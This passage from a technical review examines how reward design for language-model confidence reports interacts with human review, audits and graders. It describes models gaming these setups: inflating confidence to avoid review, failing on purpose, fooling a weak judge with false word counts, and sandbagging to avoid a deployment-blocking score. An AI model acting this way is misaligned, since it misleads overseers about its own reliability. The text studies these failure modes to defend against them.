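This fee is weakest on the hardest tasks because it is deducted only when the model succeeds. A sixth call lowers the reward for success by 2.5%. If the chance of success is 50%, the call raises the expected reward only if it adds more than about 1.3 percentage points to that chance. If the chance is 10%, it needs to add only about a quarter of a point. An overseer pays for every call, so charging the fee regardless of the outcome would match the real cost more closely.

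A fee on the whole task also doesn't identify which calls were useful. EdgeWise therefore used another model to judge each decision to hand over a step or keep it. The model trained with these judgments made 5.80 calls per task and completed 71.91% of tasks, compared with 8.97 calls and 65.17% without them. The gap in completion is only about six of the benchmark's 89 tasks, but the drop in calls is large. The total cost was still slightly higher with the judgments, at $56.96 compared with $55.05. Writing or editing code made up 43% of the steps handed over by the model trained with the judgments and 29% without them, and those steps probably needed longer replies.

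Models can also ask for help too rarely. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed essential details from programming and database tasks and gave models a tool for asking a simulated person about them. On the database tasks, four leading models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% with full information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for the missing details. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14.0% of the gaps. These models had to notice the gaps as they worked, whereas You and colleagues' prompts listed consultation as an option on every question, which may explain why the two studies found opposite errors.

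Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for the questions it asked. The model earned 0.3 for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. It learned to find more gaps with fewer wasted questions, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

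This reward strongly encourages asking questions. Even without the final reward, a question increases the model's expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. With the final reward and the typical 3.8 gaps per task, that threshold drops to about 15%. Every task contained gaps, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would interrupt a person when nothing was missing.

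A language model played the helper in all three experiments. None tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to report falsely low confidence so that a human will correct its work.

### Comparing the remedies

Charging a fee for each review is the smallest change to a pipeline that credits the model for text a human has corrected. The fee can make the model ask for review when it should, but if it is too low, the model may hand over nearly everything, as some image classifiers did. A fee also leaves the model with only a weak incentive to make an effort, and the model can still gain from deliberate errors, as in the earlier case with a perfect expert.

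Scoring only the first draft solves both problems. The reviewer still corrects the text for the user, but the task reward depends on whether the model's original answer was right. If unreviewed answers are scored the same way, review doesn't affect the model's reward. With the Brier reward added, an honest model earns p² on average, as it would in training without review, and deliberate nonsense earns 0. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 again increases the average task reward by the full 0.30.

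This remedy doesn't reward the model for asking for help. It works when the model states its confidence, a proper scoring rule rewards it for stating that confidence accurately, and a separate program applies the review threshold. The designer can then change the threshold when reviewers become busier or more tired, without retraining the model to respond to a new penalty for asking for help. The drawback is that the model no longer learns to specialize in questions that reviewers handle badly, as it would under joint training. This matters less for large, flexible models.

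Reviewers have to record a verdict on the draft before they edit it. Comparing the draft with the final text doesn't reliably show whether the draft was right, because a reviewer may reword a right answer or miss a wrong one. Long tasks are harder to score because an expert can step in before the model has a complete draft. One option is to have the model commit to its own attempt at a step before it sees the expert's version, and score that attempt. This uses extra computation but keeps the model's work separate from the expert's.

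A designer can still use the corrections by saving each question with its corrected answer and later training the model to reproduce that answer, without giving any reward for the review that produced it. The saved example should leave out the original low-confidence report, since training on the whole exchange would reinforce the report along with the answer. In a related precaution, EdgeWise excluded the larger model's text from the calculation that updated the smaller one.

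Training a model on an expert's text can also make it worse. When Song and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model to imitate expert solutions, its average score fell from 42.53% to 35.31% with full fine-tuning and rose only to 43.24% with a lighter method. Those solutions weren't corrections of the model's own mistakes, and such corrections might teach it more. A designer would still need to test the model on new questions without help, because the corrected answers can stay accurate while the model's own first drafts get worse.

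## Scoring confidence when only reviewed answers are checked

Scoring the model's first draft removes the reward for offloading, but it requires a verdict on every draft. If the review threshold is 0.8, the expert records verdicts only on answers reported with confidence below 0.8.

This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome of a case. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) relates it to *verification bias*, which medical researchers have studied for decades. Doctors order a definitive test for only some patients, often because of the result of an earlier, less reliable test. A study of only those patients can therefore misjudge the earlier test's accuracy.

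### What the checked answers can show

Calibration measured on reviewed answers can be accurate or badly wrong, depending on how the system chose which answers to review. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 cases and a perfectly calibrated model, then hid some outcomes in different ways.

When outcomes were hidden at random, every measure stayed accurate but was based on less data. When visibility depended on the model's inputs, measured calibration was still correct at each confidence level, but measured separation was wrong. The true separation was 0.84, but it measured 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to stay visible and 0.91 when easy cases were. When visibility depended on the outcome itself, measured separation stayed accurate, but the perfectly calibrated model appeared miscalibrated.

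A review threshold selects answers by their stated confidence, so it leaves calibration intact among the answers it selects. Selecting answers by user complaints would distort calibration, because users complain more often about wrong answers. Suppose users ask for a check on 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. Among answers honestly reported at 0.9, only 47% of the checked ones would then be right, and the model would look very overconfident.

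Even an accurate calibration result covers only the answers in the review queue. In the earlier batch of 1,000, suppose the model reports 0.85 for the 300 answers with p = 0.3 and reports its confidence honestly for the others. The queue then holds only the 300 answers with p = 0.7, all reported at 0.7, so calibration there is perfect. But a third of the 700 answers that skip review are wrong.

Corbin and colleagues' second experiment is closer to a working review system. They trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict whether a blood test would come back abnormal. In a simulated deployment, an alert advised doctors not to order the test when the model was confident of the result, so the most confident predictions had no test results to be checked against. Measured on the remaining tests, the models' ability to separate abnormal from normal results appeared as much as 20%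 worse than it was. Corbin and colleagues point out that such an apparent drop might lead a hospital to abandon a useful tool.

To correct for this, Corbin and colleagues withheld 5% of the alerts at random and counted each resulting label 20 times. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, which weights each observation by one divided by the chance of making it. The weighted estimates matched the true values on average, but were noisier when a smaller share of alerts was withheld. Corbin and colleagues prefer withholding alerts at random to estimating how often doctors ignore them, because doctors' decisions probably depend on things missing from the records.

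### How a 5% audit can reward misreporting

Those models were fixed, so choosing which outcomes to check could distort only the measurements. A model in training can also change its confidence reports in response to which outcomes are checked.

Suppose the expert reviews every answer with a reported confidence below 0.8 and a random 5% of the others. Leaving aside the task reward, the pipeline applies the Brier penalty to each reviewed answer and no penalty to the rest. If an answer has a 0.6 probability of being correct and the model honestly reports 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24. If the model reports 0.81 instead, the expected penalty is 0.284 when the answer is reviewed, but that happens only 5% of the time, so the overall expected penalty is about 0.014.

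Exaggerating removes 94% of the penalty. The model has the same incentive to exaggerate on almost every answer that should be reviewed, since reporting 0.8 gives a lower average penalty than reporting p honestly for every p between about 0.03 and 0.8. Even if the expert audited half of the high-confidence answers, reporting 0.81 would lower the average penalty from 0.24 to 0.14.

The penalty can be replaced with a bonus of 1 minus the squared gap. If every answer had a verdict, the added 1 wouldn't change which report scores best. Here only reviewed answers receive it, so it rewards the model for getting its answers reviewed. For an answer with p = 0.95, an honest report earns 0.048 on average, because the expert usually doesn't review it. Reporting 0.79 guarantees a review and earns 0.927 on average.

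The sign of the score therefore determines whether the model avoids review or seeks it, and no constant between 0 and 1 fixes the problem. The natural choice, 0.16, makes the average score zero at p = 0.8 with or without review. But the model still scores higher if it overstates its confidence in doubtful answers to avoid review and understates its confidence in good ones to get them reviewed. An answer with p = 0.7 scores −0.050 when reported honestly and −0.003 when reported at 0.8, while one with p = 0.95 scores 0.006 when reported honestly and 0.087 when reported at 0.79.

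A designer may not know which constant applies, because subtracting a baseline can turn a penalty into a bonus, or the reverse, depending on whether the baseline includes unreviewed answers.

Even if audits don't stop a model from inflating its confidence, they can still reveal the resulting errors. If the model reported confidence above the threshold for every doubtful answer in the batch, the expert would audit about 50 answers and find about 16 errors, compared with about 20 answers and one error if the reports were honest.

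### Solar or wind

Economists found the same problem in *decision markets*, where experts predict the result of each option before a company chooses one. The company then sees only the result of the option it chose. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit.

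The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company uses a quadratic score, like the Brier score, to pay experts for improving the forecast of the option it chooses. It cancels all payments on the other option.

If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. Suppose the expert also reports, falsely, that wind has no chance of profit. The company then chooses solar, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast. The false report has led the company to choose an investment with a 1/3 chance of profit over one that the expert knew had a 2/5 chance.

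Chen and colleagues prove that such a market can make honesty strictly best only if every option has a positive chance of being chosen, whatever the experts predict. If two experts disagree only about an option that the company will certainly not choose, any given report has the same expected payment for both of them. The same report must therefore be best for both, and it can't be honest for both.

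Testing each option with a positive probability is also enough, provided the company divides the score by that probability. If the company tests an option with probability r and pays 1/r times the usual score when it does, the average payment is r × (1/r) = 1 times the usual score. The expert then has the same incentives as if the company tested every option.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will spend more effort on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the graded question's score by that chance.

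The guarantee is expensive for the energy company because it must sometimes make the investment it considers worse. To get the same guarantee, an overseer of a language model only has to review a few extra answers that probably didn't need review.

### Dividing by the chance of review

With a 5% audit, the pipeline removes both incentives to misreport by multiplying the score of each audited answer by a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. It leaves the scores of answers below the threshold unchanged because the expert was certain to review them.

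| Answer and score | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, penalty, no weight | −0.240 | −0.014 (reports 0.81) |
| p = 0.6, penalty, weight 20 | **−0.240** | −0.284 (reports 0.81) |
| p = 0.95, bonus, no weight | 0.048 | 0.927 (reports 0.79) |
| p = 0.95, bonus, weight 20 | **0.953** | 0.927 (reports 0.79) |

The task reward needs to be weighted too. If the pipeline weights only the confidence score and credits every unreviewed answer as correct, the model keeps its original incentive to avoid review. Suppose instead that the pipeline computes Damani and colleagues' combined reward for each reviewed answer, divides it by the chance of review, and gives unreviewed answers zero. An honest model then earns p² on average, as it would if an expert had checked every answer.

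The drawback is that most answers produce no reward signal, while a few bring a large penalty. An honest report of 0.95 incurs a penalty of 18.05 when the answer is both wrong and audited, which happens about once in 400 answers. A report of 1 incurs a penalty of 20 for an audited error, compared with 1 if the expert checked every answer.

A model learns slowly from large penalties that it rarely receives. When p = 0.6, separating the average penalties for reporting 0.6 and 0.81 by twice the standard error takes about 7,000 answers at each reported confidence. If the expert checked every answer, it would take about 210 at each.

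Engineers often cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, but a cap here would again reward exaggerated confidence. Limiting each weighted penalty to 5 lowers the average penalty for reporting 0.81 when p = 0.6 from 0.284 to about 0.12, half the 0.24 penalty for reporting honestly. The weight also has to match the share of answers that experts actually audit. If it assumes 5% audits but experts complete only 3%, the average penalty for reporting 0.81 without the cap is 0.17, still less than the penalty for honesty.

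The audit rate can vary with confidence. Under the Brier score, a model that exaggerates to avoid review does best by reporting confidence just above the threshold. For example, auditing 25% of the answers between 0.8 and 0.9 would reduce the weight in that range to 4. This would require few extra audits if honest reports seldom fell there.

### Why some audits are necessary

If the designer drops the audits and no other evidence about the unreviewed answers ever arrives, the reward for skipping review can't depend on whether the answer is right. It also can't usefully vary with the report, because the model would always choose whichever high report earned the most. The reward can therefore be treated as a constant, K.

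Let an answer reported at 0.6 earn A if the expert finds it right and B if the expert finds it wrong, including any confidence reward and any review fee. Honest sorting puts two conditions on these numbers. An answer with p = 0.6 must do at least as well in review as by skipping it:

0.6A + 0.4B ≥ K.

An answer with p = 0.9 must not gain by posing as a doubtful one:

0.9A + 0.1B ≤ K.

Subtracting the first condition from the second leaves 0.3(A − B) ≤ 0, so A can't be larger than B. The same steps work for any report below the threshold, so a correct reviewed answer must not score higher than an incorrect one.

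If A and B are equal, both must equal K, and the model has no incentive to be honest. For training to favor honest sorting, reviewed answers must earn more when they are wrong than when they are right. For example, a reward could give 1 for a reviewed answer that proves wrong, 0 for one that proves right, and 0.2 for skipping review. An answer with probability p of being right then earns 1 − p on average in review, which is more than 0.2 exactly when p is below 0.8, so the model sorts its answers perfectly. But the model earns the most by writing nonsense and asking for review, because this reward fails the requirement that an honest model's reward rise with p.

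A fee for review doesn't help, because it lowers A and B equally. A better scoring rule doesn't help either, because the argument holds for any A and B.

The tangent picture leads to the same conclusion. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes every proper score for a single expert under any decision rule, and shows that the expected score can't depend on what the expert says about options that will not be tested. Answers above the confidence threshold aren't reviewed, so an honest model's expected score, plotted against its confidence, is flat there. Because the curve is convex, it can't rise at lower confidence either.

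This argument doesn't apply if there are audits, even very rare ones, because the average reward for a high report then depends on p again. Outside evidence can have the same effect, such as a customer disputing a wrong invoice months later, but the chance of that must be known and above zero for every kind of mistake.

### Filling in the missing verdicts

When audits are unavailable, a designer can try to predict the missing verdicts. Lenders call this *reject inference*. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it estimates their outcomes from those of the applicants it accepted. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses a version that assumes accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay.

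That assumption is hard to meet with a review threshold. The expert has checked no answers reported above 0.8, so a program that predicts the expert's verdicts on them has to extrapolate from answers the model marked as doubtful. Training also pushes the model toward answers that the program wrongly predicts are right.

Schubert and colleagues show that extrapolation can fail badly even when the model doesn't adapt. Doctors confirm some heart conditions only by an invasive test, and they choose whom to test partly by symptoms and blood results that don't appear on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A patient with a harmless-looking ECG who is tested anyway probably had some other alarming sign. A harmless-looking ECG can therefore be associated with more disease among tested patients, even though it is associated with less among untested patients.

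Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on tested patients to predict who would need a procedure to restore blood flow. Separation was 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, for whom the outcome was serious heart events within 30 days, it was 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing. The change of outcome could explain part of the fall but probably not all of it, because models trained on conditions that show up clearly on an ECG still reached 0.68 to 0.71 among the untested patients.

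The same thing could happen if experts checked confident answers that struck them as odd. Those answers would be wrong more often than other confident answers, so a program trained on them would learn to report too little confidence. Random audits avoid this because the expert's impressions don't affect which answers are checked.

Another approach is to leave the missing verdicts blank and calculate the best and worst cases. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, do this for basketball. After close games, the NBA reviews every foul call from the final minutes but lists only the non-calls its reviewers consider important. Across 223 games, the reports contained 591 correct foul calls and 170 missed fouls. Referees called at most 591/761, or about 78%, of the true fouls, because any unlisted misses would lower the share.

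The lower bound, 2.4%, is the share of fouls that referees would have called if every uncalled contact had been a foul, and it is too low to be useful. To treat the 78% as an estimate, Guan and Zhou have to assume that the reports list every missed foul. If the reports list only 60% of missed fouls, the figure falls to 68%.

In the batch of 1,000 answers with honest reports, the expert reviews 600 and finds 300 errors. The other 400 could contain anywhere from 0 to 400 errors, so the expert has caught between 43% and 100% of all errors. An overseer can use that range to decide whether to pay for audits. The range doesn't work as a training reward, because a worst-case assumption gives every unreviewed answer the same score, and the argument about K applies again.

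### Scoring against a fallible grader

An automatic grader can supply a verdict on every answer, but it makes mistakes. If its error rates are known, a designer can correct for them. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, as before, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start from any proper score S and replace it with

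[(1 − a) × S(c, 1) − m × S(c, 0)] ÷ (1 − a − m)

when the grader accepts the answer, and

[(1 − m) × S(c, 0) − a × S(c, 1)] ÷ (1 − a − m)

when it rejects it. The grader's errors cancel on average, so the model's expected score is the one it would have received from a perfect grader.

Suppose the grader accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It then accepts an answer with p = 0.6 about 70% of the time, so an uncorrected Brier reward would make 0.7 the best report. With the correction, an honest report of 0.6 scores −0.12 if the grader accepts the answer and −0.52 if it rejects it. The average is −0.24, the same as with an error-free grader, but the standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.18. It would rise further as a + m approached 1, where the grader's verdict carries no information.

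The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every answer the model might give, which is hard to guarantee during training. If the model finds a style of wrong answer that the grader accepts 70% of the time, while the formula still uses 40%, the model maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.6 confidence in an answer that is certainly wrong. A designer can measure the error rates on reviewed answers, but the grader may behave differently on the confident ones that skip review.

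Liu and colleagues also estimate the error rates without any true verdicts, by having at least three people judge each question. They record how often one, two or three randomly chosen judgments of a question are all "yes". This gives three equations, enough to solve for a, m and the share of questions whose true answer is "yes". The designer also has to know whether that share is above one half, because swapping every "yes" and "no" gives a second solution that fits equally well. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the resulting scores tracked forecasters' true accuracy better than earlier methods did.

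The method assumes that the questions are similar, that judges follow the same strategy throughout, and that their mistakes are independent given the true answer. Independence is the assumption least likely to hold for language models, because models trained on similar data are likely to share errors. If three judges always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the equations give an error rate of zero even though they make mistakes.

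### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* is the wider family of methods that score reports against one another when nobody knows the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model estimates how likely each answer is, with and without seeing one of the other answers. An answer scores higher if seeing it makes the others easier to predict. For instance, if it doubles the estimated probability of another model's answer, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

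Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest reward, if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. If their beliefs differ, the result holds approximately when the group is large and varied enough.

In their training experiment, they first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the estimates had only 135 million parameters and the training used no correct answers. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well.

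The method can fail when many of the peers are deceptive. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter estimator, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the models were deceptive. A much smaller estimator was less prone to this failure. Qiu and colleagues describe protection against collusion as an open problem.

For confidence rewards, a larger concern is that peer scores correlate only weakly with whether a particular answer is right. The correlation was at best 0.19, and it was −0.16 with the 7-billion-parameter estimator. Qiu and colleagues respond that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are always low, and that the correlation was 0.50 when they averaged over whole subjects. This explains only part of the weakness, because a bell-shaped score that perfectly separated right answers from an equal number of wrong ones would have a correlation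 of about 0.8. Under similar assumptions, a correlation of 0.19 means that a right answer would outscore a wrong one only about 61% of the time. The correlation also varies by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics to −0.56 in general knowledge.

Peer scores therefore look more useful for comparing models than for judging whether an answer is correct, which a Brier reward requires. The experiments rewarded answers and did not test whether the models' stated confidence became more honest.

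### Combining a guess with audits

A fallible verdict is much safer when some audits are available to correct it. Before anyone knows whether an answer will go to review, the pipeline guesses what its score would be. An unreviewed answer receives the guess. A reviewed one receives

guess + (true score − guess) ÷ r(c).

The guess cancels out on average, leaving the true score, so honest reporting stays optimal however bad the guess is. The quality of the guess affects only the noise. For an honest report of 0.95 under the combined reward with 5% audits, the reward has a standard deviation of about 4.3 with weighting alone. Guessing c², the average that an honest model would earn, reduces this to about 1.9, so training needs less than a fifth as many answers for the same precision.

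The rare penalties do get larger, from about 18 to about 35 for an audited error at 0.95 confidence, which makes any cap on rewards more harmful. A grader that can spot individual errors would reduce the noise further. If the model learned to fool that grader, training would become noisier, but exaggerating confidence still wouldn't raise the model's average reward.

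## Separating the confidence estimate from the model that answers

Random audits can give every confidence report a fair score on average, but the score also has to train the right part of the output. A single reward for the whole output trains both the answer and the report. A large confidence reward can then teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose, and credit for skipping review can lead it to overstate its confidence. Designers can separate the estimate from the answer in three ways, and the outside rule in the last row works with either of the other two.

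| Arrangement | What trains the answer | What trains the estimate | Incentive it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, two rewards | Task reward | Confidence reward | Failing on purpose, or changing the report to gain task reward |
| Separate estimator | Task reward | Verdicts on past answers | The same, and task training can't change the estimator's weights |
| Outside review rule | Task reward | Either of the above | Requesting or declining review to gain reward |

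### One model with two rewards

Ma, Wen and colleagues propose a method called Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training samples eight such outputs for each question and scores each one twice. The usual task reward acts only on the reasoning and answer tokens. The confidence tokens receive only

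−|c − target|,

where the target is halfway between the answer's own outcome (1 or 0) and the share of the eight answers that were right.

A nonsense answer with a confidence of 0 can still get an excellent confidence score, but that score only makes the model more likely to report 0, without making the nonsense answer more likely. The weight of the confidence reward therefore no longer needs the limit that applied when one reward covered the whole output.

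### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues argue that separation is needed because the two objectives push the model's weights in opposing directions. They assume an overconfident model that reports more confidence, on average, in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Making right answers more common then raises average confidence, which is already too high. Their proof compares the two gradients, the directions of weight change that improve each objective fastest, and finds that their product is

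−(slope of the calibration loss) × (covariance of confidence and correctness).

Both factors are positive for such a model, so the product is negative, which means the gradients conflict.

However, the proof assumes a fixed target for confidence, even though the target is the model's accuracy, which rises during training. Suppose a model is right half the time and reports 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.90, which is 0.40 too high. If its accuracy rises to 60% and the reports stay the same, average confidence rises to 0.91, but the gap shrinks to 0.31. In general, when the reports for right and wrong answers stay the same, average confidence can't rise by more than accuracy does, so the gap can't grow. The conflict arises only if training compares confidence with an outdated accuracy figure.

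A joint reward can still lower accuracy for a simpler reason. Under RLCR, the joint reward from Damani and colleagues, an honest model earns p², so it gains little from small improvements on hard questions. The DCPO experiments fit this explanation. On MATH-500, RLCR reached 90.2% accuracy, against 90.4% for training on correctness alone. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 much harder competition problems, it reached 32.8% against 42.5%. The difference on AIME is about three problems, so it is only suggestive.

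### What DCPO achieved

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B. GRPO here means training on correctness alone.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, probability of the generated text | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO, separate classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 56.5% | 0.139 |
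| DCPO, stated confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO kept the accuracy of correctness-only training and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR. Some of RLCR's accuracy deficit may come from the output format, because just asking the GRPO model to state a confidence lowered its accuracy by three points. The best evidence for separate rewards is that when a test removed the separation and kept the rest of DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.258.

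Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, found a different benefit in better confidence estimates on an unfamiliar subject. Their model states its confidence before it answers, and was trained with separate rewards for the confidence and the answer. After training on mathematics, it was less accurate on mathematics than a model trained with a joint reward (49.9% against 52.8%), and about equally accurate on code and factual questions. But its confidence separated right from wrong code much better, scoring 0.74 against 0.52.

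### DCPO's confidence reward isn't proper

Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to accurate average confidence under a strictly proper score. But DCPO uses the absolute gap, which isn't a proper score. The average absolute gap is smallest when the confidence equals the median of the target, rather than the mean, which minimizes the average squared gap.

Suppose every attempt at a question has p = 0.7 and the group of attempts is large. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. An honest report of 0.7 misses the target by 0.21 on average, while a report of 0.85 misses it by 0.15. The model therefore does best by reporting 0.85, which lets its answer skip review at a threshold of 0.8. With groups of eight, the best report is about 0.81, and the answer still skips review. Separating the rewards removes the task reward's incentive to exaggerate, but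 this confidence reward creates a new one.

DCPO's measured calibration was good despite this flaw, possibly because the median and mean nearly agree on questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The flaw would be clearer on questions with p near the review threshold.

Squaring the gap would help but wouldn't fully fix the target. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, prove that with a squared gap and a mixed target, the best report is a weighted average of the probability that the particular answer is right and the model's average accuracy on the question. With DCPO's equal mix and groups of eight, the weights are about 56% and 44%. If the model is right half the time on a question but can tell that one attempt has a 0.9 probability of being right, its best report is about 0.73, and the expert checks a good answer unnecessarily.

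The Brier reward on each answer's own outcome avoids this but is noisier. When Ma and colleagues removed the group average from the target but kept the absolute gap, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7%. When they instead removed the individual outcome, accuracy was almost unchanged, but calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.209.

Li and colleagues penalize the squared gap between confidence and the group's success rate, so the model does best by reporting its expected success rate on the question. A system can read that number after about 10 tokens and send the question to an expert before the model answers. RLCR's confidence on mathematics questions came after about 840 tokens. But an early estimate can't flag a bad attempt at a question the model usually gets right.

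### A separate estimator

DCPO still trains the answer and the confidence report in the same network. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, argue that this lets one objective interfere with the other. They leave the policy's training unchanged and train a small companion network to predict whether each answer is right. The companion takes the policy's hidden states (the numbers inside the policy network as it writes) as input and is trained to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the verdict on the answer. Its training gives it no reward when an answer is right or skips review, and its errors never update the policy.

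In their tests on Qwen3-8B, the companion had a calibration error of 0.096 and scored 0.896 at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR scored 0.105 and 0.857, and DCPO scored 0.139 and 0.831. The policy trained without a confidence reward was also 9.9 percentage points more accurate than RLCR and 5.0 points more accurate than DCPO. This conflicts with the original DCPO results, which showed no loss of accuracy. Differences in implementation could matter, and so could asking the model to state its confidence, which the companion doesn't need.

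The companion adds about 0.2 milliseconds to a response that takes about 372 milliseconds to generate. Ni and colleagues also compared it with an estimator of the same design trained only on the finished policy's answers. The companion did better, perhaps because it also learned from mistakes the policy made early in training and later stopped making.

The separate classifier in the DCPO experiments used only the probabilities of the generated tokens and scored 0.575 at separating right from wrong answers. Ma and colleagues concluded that adding an estimator after training is insufficient. But the companion scored much better with the same base model and training questions, which suggests that the classifier's inputs were a large part of the problem.

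A separate estimator must also be trained on the right target. In a second version of the companion, the target was 0 for a wrong answer and the group's success rate for a right one. If every attempt has a 0.7 chance of being right, the average target is about 0.5, so an estimator that fits the targets perfectly would report about 0.5 instead of 0.7. The simpler version, with targets of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, doesn't have this problem.

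The estimator can be a different language model. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on records of whether eight models' answers were correct. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the trained model predicted the correctness of Gemma3-27B's answers with a calibration error of 0.029. The error was 0.197 when they used an untrained model's probability of judging the answer correct.

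### Leaving the review decision to a program

Given an accurate confidence estimate, a program can compare it with the threshold, so the answering model doesn't have to decide whether it needs help. Training then can't reward the model for asking too often or too rarely, because it never asks. In the earlier consultation experiments, a program that applied the stated costs also made better decisions than the models did.

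A program can instead use the estimates to keep errors within a limit, which Xiao and colleagues set at 5% of accepted answers. At that limit, their estimator allowed 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions the system answers without abstaining) than Llama3-70B's own confidence did.

The review rule's decisions are only as stable as the confidence reports they depend on. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used differently worded but equivalent prompts to ask models for their confidence in the same fixed answers. On 100 trivia questions, changing the wording moved the reports by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and changed 4% to 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8. A designer who relies on stated confidence should therefore fix the prompt's wording before setting the threshold.

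### Confessions as a separate report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes using the two-reward design for reports about misconduct. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats successfully can keep its reward and earn more by admitting what it did.

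According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used the confession step in 25% of training, on examples where it didn't train the main task. Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it broke no instruction. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

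One experiment trained a model's answers and its confessions against a weak judge that was bad at counting words. Asked to write sentences of set lengths, the model learned to label them with false word counts. The judge's accuracy on the main answers fell, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a programming example. If a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, the trick has the higher expected reward. A lie in the confession may also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission can point to the evidence, and it has the higher expected reward if the judge accepts it more than half the time.

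This argument is weaker for misconduct that is hard to detect or explain. Suppose the judge notices an unmentioned trick 1% of the time but misunderstands an honest account of it 5% of the time. A confession that lists only minor faults would then score better than one that also describes the trick. Barak and colleagues found that confession training generally made models more likely to admit bad behavior, but results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Most of those failures were borderline. The model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to avoid a score that would block its deployment.

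Confidence reports are harder to score than confessions. A judge can check a confession against the transcript but can't tell from it whether 0.7 was the right probability for a single answer. OpenAI also found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as the model not realizing it had made a mistake. A reviewer most needs an accurate confidence estimate in those cases. The confession experiments therefore support using separate rewards to encourage candor, but they provide less evidence about whether a model can estimate its own accuracy.

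Using the reports can also undo the separation. ML Safety Newsletter warns that training away the misbehavior a model confesses would favor both models that behave well and models that hide their misbehavior. Human review creates the same problem if a low estimate sends an answer to an expert whose check lowers the task reward.

### Updates spread through shared weights

DCPO controls which tokens each reward acts on, but every update changes weights that the model uses for all its tokens. Training the confidence report can therefore affect the answers, and vice versa. Ni and colleagues found that accuracy declined under both RLCR and DCPO as confidence estimates improved, but stayed comparatively stable in the policy with a separate companion. Accuracy fell less under DCPO than under RLCR, as one would expect if restricting the confidence reward to a few tokens reduces interference without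 eliminating it.

The interference can be severe if the task reward stops, as in the earlier experiments with the Brier reward alone. When Li and colleagues trained a model first for accuracy and then only for confidence, it began to reply that it needed more information, with a stated confidence of 0.003.

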